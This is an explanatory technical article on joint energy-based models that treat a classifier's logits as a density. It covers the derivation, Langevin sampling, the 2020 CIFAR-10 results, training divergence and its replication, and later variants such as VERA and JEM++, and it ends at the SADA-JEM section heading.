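# Training classifiers as joint energy-based models: effects on calibration, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection

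## How a classifier's scores can define a probability density

A joint energy-based model (JEM) is a classifier whose output scores also define a probability density over its inputs. An ordinary image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class, such as 90% cat and 10% dog. These probabilities add up to one for every input, even static or a photograph of something outside all the classes, so they do not directly measure how typical the input is. A JEM returns class probabilities and also a number that should be higher the more the input resembles the training data.

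Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues introduced the method in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They reported three gains over standard training. Their classifier was better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. It was also more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Finally, it was better at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means distinguishing inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it. All three matter for deciding when to rely on a classifier's output and when to send a case to a human instead.

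### Logits, softmax and energy

A classifier with K classes is a function f that turns an input x into K real numbers. These raw scores are the logits, and f(x)[y] stands for the logit of class y. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′])

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct label.

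An energy-based model (EBM) has a different purpose, which is to describe how probable the inputs themselves are. It attaches to each input a single number, the energy E(x), and converts energies to a density like this:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Low energy means high density. The exponential keeps the density positive, and the normalizing constant Z makes it integrate to one. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, stress the freedom this allows in choosing the energy function E. Almost any network that returns a number can serve as E, including architectures developed for classification, whereas other kinds of density model restrict the form of the network so that the density integrates to one.

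The drawback of that freedom is that the normalising constant Z, a sum over all possible inputs, has too many terms to compute. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With 256 levels per value, the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. Two inputs are still easy to compare, because Z cancels in the ratio of their densities: p(a)/p(b) = exp(E(b) − E(a)).

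### The joint density and the marginal energy

Softmax and EBM both exponentiate a score and divide by a total. In the softmax the total runs over the labels for one input, so each input has its own denominator. Grathwohl and colleagues replaced those separate denominators with one constant for all inputs and labels together:

p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

This is a joint density over pairs of input and label, and the energy of a pair is minus its logit. The network needs no extra layers or weights. Z is now the integral over x of Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]), which is finite for images because pixel values are bounded.

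Summing over the labels gives the density of the input alone:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Matching this to exp(−E(x))/Z and taking logarithms gives the energy of an input regardless of its label, the marginal energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y])

The log of summed exponentials behaves like a softened maximum, so an input has low marginal energy if at least one of its logits is high.

Dividing the joint density by the density of the input recovers the class probabilities. Both have Z in the denominator, so it cancels:

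p(y|x) = p(x,y) / p(x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′])

That is the ordinary softmax again. Anyone who uses a JEM only to classify can forget about Z, and about the density altogether.

A small example with three classes shows what the new reading adds.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 1, 0 | 2, −2, −3 |
| Sum of exponentials | 152.13 | 7.57 |
| Class probabilities | 0.9756, 0.0179, 0.0066 | 0.9756, 0.0179, 0.0066 |
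| Marginal energy | −5.02 | −2.02 |

The classifier gives A and B the same class probabilities, with the top class at about 0.976. Their marginal energies differ by 3, and exp(3) is about 20, so the joint model assigns A about 20 times the density of B. Only differences in energy between inputs are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every logit of every input would shift all the energies equally, and Z would absorb the change.

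### What cross-entropy training leaves undetermined

B's logits are A's logits minus 3. Shifting them by any other amount would also leave the softmax unchanged, and the amount can vary from input to input. Adding a function g(x) to all the logits of x multiplies the numerator of the softmax and every term of its denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, wrote this out for the loss. Cross-entropy equals −f(x)[y] + log Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′]), so the shift enters once as −g(x) and once as +g(x). *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) contains a proof of the converse, that only a common shift leaves the softmax unchanged, so the softmax determines the logits for each input up to exactly one number.

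One number per input is also all that a density consists of. The shift turns the marginal energy E(x) into E(x) − g(x), and since g can be any function, the same classifier is compatible with any density over inputs whatever. A little algebra separates the part of the energy that classification fixes from the part it does not:

−E(x) = (mean of the logits) − (mean over classes of log p(y|x))

For input A this is 2 + 3.02, and for input B it is −1 + 3.02. Cross-entropy training does not constrain the mean logit, which is the first term in each sum. It does shape the 3.02 term, which depends only on the class probabilities, and this is one reason energies from an ordinary classifier can be of some use in OOD detection.

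Gradient descent also applies no direct pressure to raise or lower all the logits of an input together. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability, minus one for the correct class, and *The Z-loss* (2016) points out that these gradients always sum to zero. For input A, if the first class is correct, they are about −0.024, 0.018 and 0.007, which sum to zero up to rounding. The mean logit still drifts during training because all inputs share the network's weights, but its final value depends on the initial weights, the architecture and the regularisation. No term in the loss ties it to how common such inputs are.

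The logits of a real network can also change without changing its softmax outputs. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a version of VGG19, a well-known image classifier, that was altered in this way. The researchers computed heatmaps meant to show which part of a picture the network had used to find a football. The heatmaps computed from the logits were strongly distorted and pointed to the upper left corner, while those computed from the softmax outputs did not change.

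Srinivas and Fleuret tested an ordinary classifier, an 18-layer residual network trained to 78.01% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. They added random noise to the images and measured how much each class's logit changed. This change determines the ratio of the two densities for that class, so the normalizing constant Z isn't needed. On average, the network gave the noisy images a higher density than the real ones. Grathwohl and colleagues' often-quoted remark that every standard classifier has a generative model hidden in it is therefore right only in the sense that the classifier's logits can define a density, because ordinary training doesn't teach the classifier the density of real images.

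### The likelihood gradient

Learning the density means adjusting the network's weights θ so that the training inputs become more probable, in other words maximising the average of log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. The derivative of −E(x) is routine. The derivative of log Z looks hopeless, since Z itself is out of reach, but as Song and Kingma show line by line, it turns into something one can estimate. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights:

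∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∇ ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

= (1/Z) ∫ exp(−E(x)) · (−∇E(x)) dx

= ∫ p(x) · (−∇E(x)) dx

The opening line is the derivative of a logarithm, the next is the chain rule, and the last uses the definition of p(x). What remains is an average of −∇E over inputs drawn from the model's own density. Hence

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) + average of ∇E(x′) over samples x′ from the model

Moving the parameters up this gradient lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples the model currently generates. The average update is zero when these two effects cancel.

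A one-parameter model shows what the samples do. Let E(x) = a·x²/2, which gives a bell curve whose average x² is 1/a. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to a is then ½(average x² of the model samples − average x² of the data). If the data have an average x² of 4 and a starts at 1, the gradient is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so a falls and the curve widens until a = 0.25, where the model's average x² is also 4. Without the samples, the gradient would stay at −2. The energy would keep falling at every nonzero x, and once a reached zero, the area under the curve would be infinite.

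For a JEM, the derivative of log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) with respect to each logit is the class probability p(y|x). These derivatives sum to one, whereas those of the cross-entropy loss sum to zero. Training on p(x) therefore adjusts the shift common to all logits, which training on p(y|x) leaves unchanged.

### Drawing samples with Langevin dynamics

A single exact sample from the model would give an unbiased estimate of the average over samples, but exact samples are not available for a deep network. The usual substitute is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from random noise and repeats the update

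x_next = x − (α/2) · ∇_x E(x) + noise, with the noise drawn from a normal distribution of variance α

Here ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Z does not depend on x, so it does not affect this gradient. *Learning Energy-Based Models as Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling* (2017) describes the gradient step as reducing the energy and the noise as increasing the entropy, meaning that the noise keeps the samples spread out. Without the noise, the chain would descend to the nearest low point of the energy and stay there, so it would find peaks of the density instead of sampling fairly from it.

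Under regularity conditions, the theory guarantees correct samples only in the limit of infinitely many steps whose size shrinks to zero, and practice is far from that limit. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that with the correct ratio of step to noise, the noise overwhelms the gradient once the steps are large enough to be useful. They therefore set α to 2 but gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of the correct √2 (about 1.41), on images with pixel values from −1 to 1. With noise about 140 times too weak, the procedure is close to plain gradient descent on the energy, and they say it is no longer a valid sampler.

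Chains also have to be short, since one SGLD step takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary classifier training. A common way to save computation is to start new chains from a replay buffer of earlier samples, so that each one continues an earlier chain. Truncated chains bias the gradient estimate, and Song and Kingma warn that an EBM trained this way may not capture the data distribution faithfully. A JEM's density is best thought of as the result of training with this imperfect sampler, and it may not be the maximum-likelihood fit described in the derivation.

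### Precursors

The link between classifiers and densities was not new in 2019. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, derived a density from a softmax classifier by defining, for each class c separately,

p(x|c) = exp(f(x)[c]) · q(x) / Z_c

where q is a reference distribution of Gaussian white noise. They trained such models with Langevin sampling and the gradient above, and generated textures and simple objects. Because each class has its own unknown constant Z_c, the logits alone do not give class probabilities. One also needs a correction for every class that contains log Z_c.

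Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, scaled EBM training up to CIFAR-10 and to versions of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They started 95% of their chains from a replay buffer and the rest from uniform noise. When they used the negative energies of the classes as logits, the model classified 49.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. That is well above the 10% of blind guessing but useless as a classifier by the standards of the time. Grathwohl and colleagues blame the separate constants for this. Their own model has one Z for all classes, and they split its training objective differently:

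log p(x,y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

The log p(y|x) term is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which can be computed exactly. Only log p(x) needs SGLD, so the sampler's bias does not directly affect the classification term. The decomposition is not specific to photographs. Cheng and Courville (2023) applied it to particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider in *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics*.

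### Why modelling the inputs might help a classifier

It is not obvious that learning p(x) should improve a classifier's predictions, because the class probabilities depend only on p(y|x). If a separate network modelled p(x), training it would not change any prediction. In a joint energy-based model, p(x) and p(y|x) share parameters, so any benefit to the predictions has to come through those parameters.

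Statisticians had worked on this question long before deep EBMs. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, contrasted two ways to choose parameters, by the joint probability of inputs and labels or by the probability of the labels given the inputs. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) treated generative and discriminative models as two choices of prior over the parameters. *A Geometric View of Conjugate Priors* (2010) describes this as keeping one set of parameters for classifying and another for modelling the inputs, with a prior that ties them together. The model is fully generative if the prior forces the two sets to be equal, and fully discriminative if it leaves them independent. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found that models between these extremes performed best when there were few labelled examples.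 The density then acts as a regulariser, using the structure of the inputs to choose among parameter settings that fit the labels about equally well.

A JEM uses one set of weights for both jobs and sits at the generative end of that scale. Sharing all the weights does not guarantee that learning the density will change the class probabilities. For any density p(x) and any class probabilities p(y|x), the logits f(x)[y] = log p(x) + log p(y|x) reproduce both. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore learn the density entirely through the shift common to all the logits and leave every class probability unchanged. Any coupling comes from the limits of a real network, whose logits all depend on the same features, and from the course of training. The mathematics does not determine whether the effect on predictions will be good, bad or negligible.

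Grathwohl and colleagues offered a reason to expect more robustness, which is that SGLD training resembles adversarial training, the standard defence. Adversarial training uses gradients to build inputs that make the network fail, then adjusts the weights to correct those failures. SGLD training also builds inputs by following gradients, then adjusts the weights to raise their energy. Given this resemblance, a gain in robustness might come from smoothing the network around such inputs and have little to do with the quality of the density.

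Srinivas and Fleuret found something similar. They trained one CIFAR-100 network with score matching, which fits a density through its gradients without needing Z or samples, and another with a simple penalty on the size of the logit gradients. They generated images of each class from these two networks and an unmodified one, and had a separately trained classifier label them. It assigned the intended class to 72.75% of images from the score-matched network, 80.07% from the penalised network and 59.47% from the unmodified one. The researchers were surprised that the penalty did better than score matching, because it has no density objective.

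OOD detection is a partial exception to this because it can use p(x) itself as the score, regardless of how the class probabilities have changed. A defence that runs a few SGLD steps on a suspicious input before classifying it also uses p(x) directly.

### How researchers measure the gains

The experiments repeatedly use four measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. An ECE of 0 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, and chance gives 0.5. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has perturbed them within a stated limit. The limit applies either to the change in any single pixel value (the L∞ norm) or to the Euclidean size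 of the whole change (the L2 norm). Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones in the feature space of a pretrained network, and lower is better.

FID is an unreliable substitute for the likelihood, which nobody can compute for a JEM. Grathwohl and colleagues list a published FID of 48.9 for Glow, a different type of generative model, but they obtained 107 with the official FID code.

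## The original model of 2020 and why its training diverged

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the first JEMs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The network was a WideResNet-28-10, an image classifier with 28 layers that are ten times wider than those of an ordinary residual network. They tuned the training settings on CIFAR-10 and used the same ones for the other two datasets.

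### The training algorithm

Every update of the weights takes six steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, scale the pixels to the range −1 to 1, and add a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.03).
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss on this batch.
3. Choose a starting point for each sampling chain. With probability 0.95 it is a random entry from a replay buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, and otherwise it is uniform noise.
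4. Run 20 SGLD steps on the marginal energy. Each step moves the image by 1 times the energy gradient and adds noise of standard deviation 0.01.
5. Add the energy difference between the real images and the finished samples to the cross-entropy, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.
6. Return the samples to the buffer.

With x for a real image and x̂ for a finished sample, the loss is

L = cross-entropy(x, y) + E(x) − E(x̂)

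The two parts have equal weight. The published pseudocode reverses the energy difference, so minimising it as written would make real images less probable.

Since 5% of the starting points are fresh noise, a chain lasts for 20 rounds on average, or 400 SGLD steps. Training used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and ran for 150 epochs (passes through the training set), which took about 36 hours on one GPU. The learning rate started at 0.0001 and was multiplied by 0.3 after epochs 50 and 100. With 20 SGLD steps, each update takes roughly 20 times as much computation as in ordinary classifier training, which is hard to reconcile with the "little overhead" claimed in the abstract.

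Grathwohl and colleagues also tried drawing samples by picking a class at random, running SGLD on that class's logit alone, and then discarding the label. The resulting images looked better to them, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 91.2%, so they kept the marginal energy.

### Accuracy

The researchers removed batch normalization, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over the current batch. Batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so an image would have no fixed energy. The researchers add in a footnote that they later trained JEMs with batch normalization without trouble, but they give no results.

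The CIFAR-10 results are below. SNGAN and NCSN are two image generators of the time that do not classify.

| Model | Accuracy | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet with batch normalization | 95.8% | – | – |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 93.6% | – | – |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.76 | 38.4 |
| JEM, separate density for each class | 30.1% | 6.36 | 61.8 |
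| SNGAN | – | 8.59 | 25.5 |
| NCSN | – | 8.91 | 25.3 |

The JEM is 2.9 points less accurate than the standard network. The missing batch normalization accounts for 2.2 of those points, and the energy training accounts for the remaining 0.7, or 70 of the 10,000 test images. On SVHN, the energy training did not reduce accuracy. The JEM reached 96.7% and the plain network without batch normalization reached 96.6%. On CIFAR-100, the JEM reached 72.2% and the same architecture without energy training reached 74.2%. None of these figures has error bars. The JEM's accuracy compares well with that of earlier models that combined classification and density estimation, the best of which reached 70.3% on CIFAR-10.

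Learning the density did not make the classifier noticeably more accurate on any of the three datasets. It also did not help when labels were scarce, where Lasserre, Bishop and Minka had found that hybrid models helped most. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the plain network reached 78.0% accuracy and the JEM 74.9%. Grathwohl and colleagues then added the rest of the training set without labels, which only a model of p(x) can use, and were surprised that accuracy did not improve.

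One possible reason is that classification and image generation compete for the network's capacity. In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) trained a modified JEM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They noticed that accuracy usually fell when the generated images improved during training. They suspected that the network was too small, because they did not see the same trade-off on speech data.

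### Sample quality

The Inception Score rates generated images using a separate, pretrained classifier. It is high if that classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes. The JEM scored 8.76, higher than the 8.3 that Du and Mordatch reported for their EBM and slightly higher than the score of SNGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

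Much of the JEM's Inception Score of 8.76 comes from the choice of images. Grathwohl and colleagues pooled five replay buffers from the last few epochs and kept only the 10% of samples with the highest class probability under the JEM itself. The Inception Score rewards confident classification, so it favours images that a classifier has preselected for confidence. Without the selection, samples from a single buffer scored 7.82, and pooling the buffers made almost no difference (7.79). Du and Mordatch's model scored 6.02 on unselected samples from a single model, so the JEM still scores higher than that model, but it scores lower than SNGAN. The choice of software affects the score about as much. With a second public implementation of the Inception Score, the JEM scored 7.13.

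The JEM does less well on FID, where its score of 38.4 is much worse than those of SNGAN and NCSN and about the same as Du and Mordatch's 37.9. The abstract's claim that the samples rival those of recent GANs therefore rests on the Inception Score. The description of the selection refers only to "the reported scores", so it is also unclear whether the FID was computed from the selected tenth or from all the samples.

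Oddly, the 100 generated images with the highest log-density, log p(x), were all cars. Within each class, the images with the highest density showed a centred object on a white background, and those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds such as forest.

### Why a separate density for each class fails

The 30.1% in the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same network on a different split of the joint density, the one that earlier EBMs had used:

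log p(x,y) = log p(x|y) + log p(y)

As in those EBMs, each class then has its own unknown constant Z_y, whose logarithm must be subtracted from the logit before classes can be compared. Suppose an image has a logit of 5 for cat and 4 for dog, and both classes are equally common. If log Z is larger by 3 for cat, subtracting this difference leaves 2 for cat against 4 for dog, so dog is the correct choice even though cat has the higher logit.

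The new objective also lacks the cross-entropy term, the only one that directly compares the classes on the same image. Instead, training raises the cat logit on real cats and lowers it on cats generated by SGLD, so the sampler's errors directly affect classification. Because the ablation introduced separate constants and dropped the cross-entropy at the same time, it can't show which change did more damage. It does suggest that a JEM's accuracy comes from the cross-entropy term, since the same network reaches 93.6% when trained with that term alone.

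### What the sampler targets

The noise in a JEM's sampler is about 140 times too weak for its step size, and a short calculation shows which density such a sampler would produce. In valid Langevin dynamics, noise of standard deviation 0.01 goes with a gradient step of 0.01²/2 = 0.00005. A JEM's sampler combines the same noise with a gradient step of 1, which is 20,000 times as large. Its update is therefore a valid Langevin update for a different energy, 20,000 · E:

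x_next = x − 0.00005 · ∇(20,000 · E(x)) + 0.01 · noise, with standard normal noise

If the steps are small enough and the chain is long, the samples follow a density proportional to exp(−20,000 · E(x)), whereas the model's density is proportional to exp(−E(x)).

Physicists would call this sampling at a very low temperature. *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling (2020)* uses the same terms to describe choosing the step size and noise separately, and lists the original JEM among the works that choose them this way. Knopov (2026), in *Canonical joint energy-based model on CIFAR-10*, also notes that Langevin dynamics with fixed noise has a long-run density of the form exp(−βE), but does not work out β.

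The factor greatly magnifies small differences in energy. If two images differ in energy by 0.001, the one with lower energy is 0.1% more probable under the model's density, but exp(20), or about 485 million, times more probable under the density that the sampler targets. The chain should therefore settle in the regions of lowest energy and rarely leave them.

Training with this sampler can produce good samples from an energy that is far too flat, as the bell curve with energy E(x) = a·x²/2 shows. With a = 0.25, the model's average x² is 4, but the sampler's update becomes x_next = 0.75·x + 0.01·noise, which has a long-run average x² of about 0.0002. If the data have an average x² of 4, the training gradient keeps lowering a until the samples spread out as widely as the data, which happens at about a = 0.0000125. The samples then look right, but the density exp(−E) has an average x² of 80,000,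 about 20,000 times that of the data.

The approximation assumes steps that are small compared with the curvature of the energy, and a step of 1 is often too large. In the bell-curve example, the exact long-run average of x² is 0.0001/(a(2 − a)), which agrees with the low-temperature formula only for small a. At a = 1 it is twice the value the formula gives. Above a = 2 there is no long-run average, because every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. In an image model, the limits on pixel values would keep such a chain from diverging, but it still would not settle near a minimum.

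The calculation also assumes that the chain runs long enough for its samples not to depend on where it started. At a = 0.0000125 this takes tens of thousands of steps, but a JEM's chains average 400, and the energy changes with every update in the meantime. The sampler therefore moves towards the density exp(−20,000·E), but its actual samples do not necessarily follow it.

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) studied such short chains in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. They found that if gradients overwhelm the noise, sampling resembles gradient descent, and the network adjusts the slope of its energy so that the chains get from their starting points to realistic images in the steps available. The images can look good even though the sampler has not converged. When they ran the chains of earlier EBMs for much longer, they got oversaturated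 images with much lower energy than real ones. They concluded that such a model should not be described as an approximate density of its training data. To get realistic images from long chains, they needed matched step and noise, 500 steps per update even with a buffer, and plain gradient descent instead of Adam. They did not test a JEM, but it met none of these conditions, since it used mismatched noise, 20 steps and Adam.

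An observation by Grathwohl and colleagues suggests the same. On CIFAR-10, the young chains in the buffer almost always showed frogs and the old ones almost always showed cars. If a valid sampler had converged, the proportion of each class would not depend on the age of the chains. The researchers attributed this pattern to a flaw of persistent chains. It is also consistent with a sampler that keeps moving toward lower energy, since cars had the highest density and therefore the lowest energy.

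The factor of 20,000 multiplies all energies equally, so it leaves the ranking of inputs by energy unchanged but alters how many times more probable one input is than another.

### How the energies run away

The energy part of the loss, E(x) − E(x̂), has no lower limit, so the network could reduce it forever by lowering the energy of real images and raising that of samples. Only the sampler prevents this, by finding new points with energies as low as those of the real images. Grathwohl and colleagues describe a stable region in which the two sets of energies stay in the same range, so that the network has to learn something about images to distinguish real ones from samples.

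Nijkamp and colleagues explain how training usually stays in that region. If real images have lower energy than the samples, an update tends to make the energy steeper. Steeper slopes carry the next samples downhill faster, until they have lower energy than the real images. The updates then flatten the energy again, and stable training alternates between steepening and flattening. A long run of steepening updates sends the energies towards infinity, while a long run of flattening updates makes the energy the same everywhere. The energy tends to go flat when training uses persistent chains with weak noise, and the researchers credit occasional restarts from noise with preventing this. The 5% restarts in a JEM therefore help prevent flattening as well as adding variety.

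In the failures that Grathwohl and colleagues saw, the program occasionally drew a sample from the buffer whose energy was far above average, higher even than that of random noise. The gradient for this sample was orders of magnitude larger than for the others, so it dominated the update and the model diverged.

The direction of the update makes this worse, because training raises the energy of samples, even those whose energy is already too high. The derivatives of the marginal energy with respect to the logits are the negative class probabilities, so they never exceed one in size. A huge gradient must therefore come from inside the network, and without batch normalization, little limits how large the internal signals grow.

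It is also unclear how a sampler that moves downhill in energy can end up so high. It may overshoot, as with the bell curve at a > 2. Or the sample may have had a low energy when it entered the buffer, and the network has changed since. With 64 samples per update, the batch size that Knopov later used, an entry in a buffer of 10,000 is drawn about once every 156 updates. Grathwohl and colleagues did not trace the source of the outliers.

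### Attempts to stabilise training

Grathwohl and colleagues tried to limit the damage from the outlier by capping the size of the gradient, capping the energies, ignoring samples with unusual energies, and using many other heuristics. None stabilised training without making the classifier or the samples worse.

Lowering the learning rate and taking more SGLD steps per update consistently made a diverged model more stable, but both slow down learning. Most often the researchers went back to a saved checkpoint and continued with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they raised the number of SGLD steps from 20 to 40, which they say stabilised the model.

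They also tried starting every chain from noise instead of using the buffer. This was more stable, but it needed at least 80 steps per update, four times the computation, and even these models diverged late in training. They still recommend this method to anyone with enough computing time.

The models behind the published results regularly diverged during training, and the researchers had to restart them. The restarts depended on their judgement, so another team using the same settings could end up with a different model.

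### Later attempts to reproduce the model

Sustek and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology and Johns Hopkins University, also report that JEM training often diverges, and that going back to the last saved epoch seemed the only reliable remedy. They could not train a JEM at all on a new task, recognising phonemes in speech, until they modified the procedure.

They blame poor samples in general more than rare outliers. SGLD often returned samples whose energies were not comparable to those of the training data, so real and generated examples contributed very unequally to the gradient. The best sampler settings also changed during training, while a standard JEM keeps them fixed. The two accounts are compatible, since an outlier is an extreme case of a poor sample. They offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and their manuscript still contains notes to themselves about unfinished passages.

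Knopov first described the closest replication in June 2026, in the short conference abstract cited above. The abstract reports an accuracy of 92.88% on CIFAR-10 and the divergence of all four training runs between epochs 115 and 131, but it is too short to include most of the details needed to judge the result. Knopov (2026) supplied those details two months later, along with code and data, in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*.

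Knopov rebuilt the network without batch normalization and checked the settings against the original code. The main difference was that the new runs used 40 SGLD steps from the first epoch, whereas the original team had switched to 40 late in training to rescue it. Two runs used ordinary SGLD, and the other two alternated steps with and without noise, also 40 in total.

The 92.88% accuracy comes from the better of the two SGLD runs, at its last stable checkpoint before the collapse. The other run reached 92.45%. Both are close to the original 92.9%, so the 2020 model's accuracy was reproduced. The samples were somewhat worse, with FIDs of 44.5 and 45.0 against the original 38.4. Knopov suggests that the shorter training may partly explain this, but did not test it. The gap would also be wider if the original FID was computed on selected samples, because Knopov used the whole buffer.

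The replication also casts doubt on what the FID measures. Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that taking samples from the buffer is the same as drawing new ones from the model. Knopov generated 10,000 new images from noise, with 1,000 SGLD steps each, and their FID was 52.9, about 8 points worse than the buffer's FID in the same run. The sampler with half as many noisy steps did worse, at 57.8, so the noise makes some difference to images generated from scratch, even though it is weak.

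All four runs collapsed. The SGLD runs ended at epochs 116 and 122, and the other two at epochs 132 and 115. The abstract gives 131 instead of 132 because that run collapsed in epoch 131 and the program stopped it in the next. By then the learning rate was 0.000009, its lowest scheduled value. So neither 40 steps nor the scheduled cuts in the learning rate prevented divergence, although similar remedies had helped the original team. Knopov did not restart the runs, so the experiment does not show whether a restart would have carried them to epoch 150.

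For two of the runs, the log includes the epoch of the collapse. In the stable epochs before the collapse, the samples had an average energy of about −0.3, slightly lower than the real images. During the collapse, the average energy of the samples rose to between 37 and 38, while that of the real images rose only to 0.6 in one run and 1.0 in the other. The largest gradient in each epoch had typically been around 13, and never above 32 after the first epoch, but it jumped to 75,000 in one run and 84,000 in the other. Accuracy on the test images fell to between 12% and 24%.

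The samples' energies diverged while those of the real images barely changed, as would be expected if the problem started in the buffer. This does not prove that a single outlier was responsible. Knopov had not kept records of individual batches and therefore reports only an association. A direct test would be to repeat a run up to the collapse, remove the suspected sample, and see whether training continues.

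A careful reimplementation can match the published accuracy and still fail to complete the published 150 epochs, although four runs of one architecture on one dataset cannot establish how often JEMs diverge in general. The classifiers saved before the collapse work normally, but the collapse point varied by 17 epochs between runs, and each run took more than a day on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

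## Later recipes: other samplers, smoother training and diffusion

SGLD chains take up most of the original JEM's training compute, and its collapses also seem to start in them. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published four successors that still treat a classifier's logits as a density but learn it differently. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from each model's own paper.

| Model | Source of samples during training | Accuracy | FID |
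|---|---|---|---|
| Original JEM | 20 SGLD steps from noise or a buffer | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| VERA | A second network that generates images | 93.2% | 30.5 |
| JEM++ | SGLD with limited steps and better starting points | 94.1% | 38.0 |
| SADA-JEM | SGLD, with smoother training of the weights | 95.5% | 9.41 |
| EGC | None (the network learns to remove noise) | 95.9% | 3.30 |

An ordinary WideResNet with batch normalization reached 95.8% in Grathwohl and colleagues' experiments, so SADA-JEM and EGC roughly match a standard classifier.

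### VERA: a generator instead of a sampler

Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *No MCMC for Me*, trained a second network, a generator, that produces a sample in a single pass. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of step-by-step samplers that includes SGLD.) Their method, VERA, relies on a property of the normalizing constant. For any distribution q over images,

log Z ≥ (average of −E(x) over images drawn from q) + (entropy of q)

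The two sides are equal only if q is the model's density. Training the generator to maximize the right-hand side therefore pushes the distribution of its images towards the model's density.

The bell curve with energy E(x) = a·x²/2 shows why the entropy term is needed. If q is also a bell curve, centred at zero with variance v, the right-hand side is −a·v/2 + ½ log v plus a constant. This is largest at v = 1/a, the model's true variance. Without the entropy term, the best choice would be v = 0, which puts every sample at the point of lowest energy. The entropy term thus keeps the samples spread out, as the noise does in Langevin sampling.

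Training alternates between the two networks. The generator learns to produce varied images of low energy, and the classifier learns to lower the energy of real images and raise that of generated ones. The generator's entropy is hard to compute exactly because that requires considering every random code that could have produced a given image. VERA approximates it by considering only codes close to the one the generator used.

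VERA is 0.3 points more accurate than the original JEM, a difference of 30 test images, and its FID is about 8 points better. Its developers claim only that it matches the original's performance with faster and more stable training. VERA needs a second network, a generator, and introduces its own bias. An imperfect generator underestimates log Z, which makes the training data look more probable than they are. If the generator never produces images from some low-energy region, training never raises the energy there.

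### JEM++: limited steps and better starting points

Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, kept SGLD but limited how far a single step can move an image, a method they call proximal SGLD. This limit directly addresses overshooting, one suspected cause of divergence. Grathwohl and colleagues had instead tried capping the gradient that updates the weights.

To save computation, Yang and Ji adapted a shortcut from fast adversarial training. An SGLD step normally computes a gradient through the whole network. Because the image enters only at the first layer, the shortcut computes the full gradient once and reuses most of it for several small steps, recalculating only the first layer's part.

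JEM++ also starts new chains from a mixture of normal distributions, one per class, fitted to the training images, instead of from uniform noise. These starting points are blurry but have roughly the right colours and layout, so SGLD doesn't have to change them as much.

These starting points allowed Yang and Ji to restore batch normalization, since they are statistically much closer to photographs than pure noise is.

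JEM++, which restores batch normalization, is 1.2 points more accurate than the original JEM. Batch normalization could explain the whole gain, since it adds 2.2 points to the ordinary classifier's accuracy. JEM++ is still 1.7 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier with batch normalization. The FID hardly changed, from 38.4 to 38.0, so the main benefits of JEM++ are speed and stability.

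### SADA-JEM: smoother training and unaltered images

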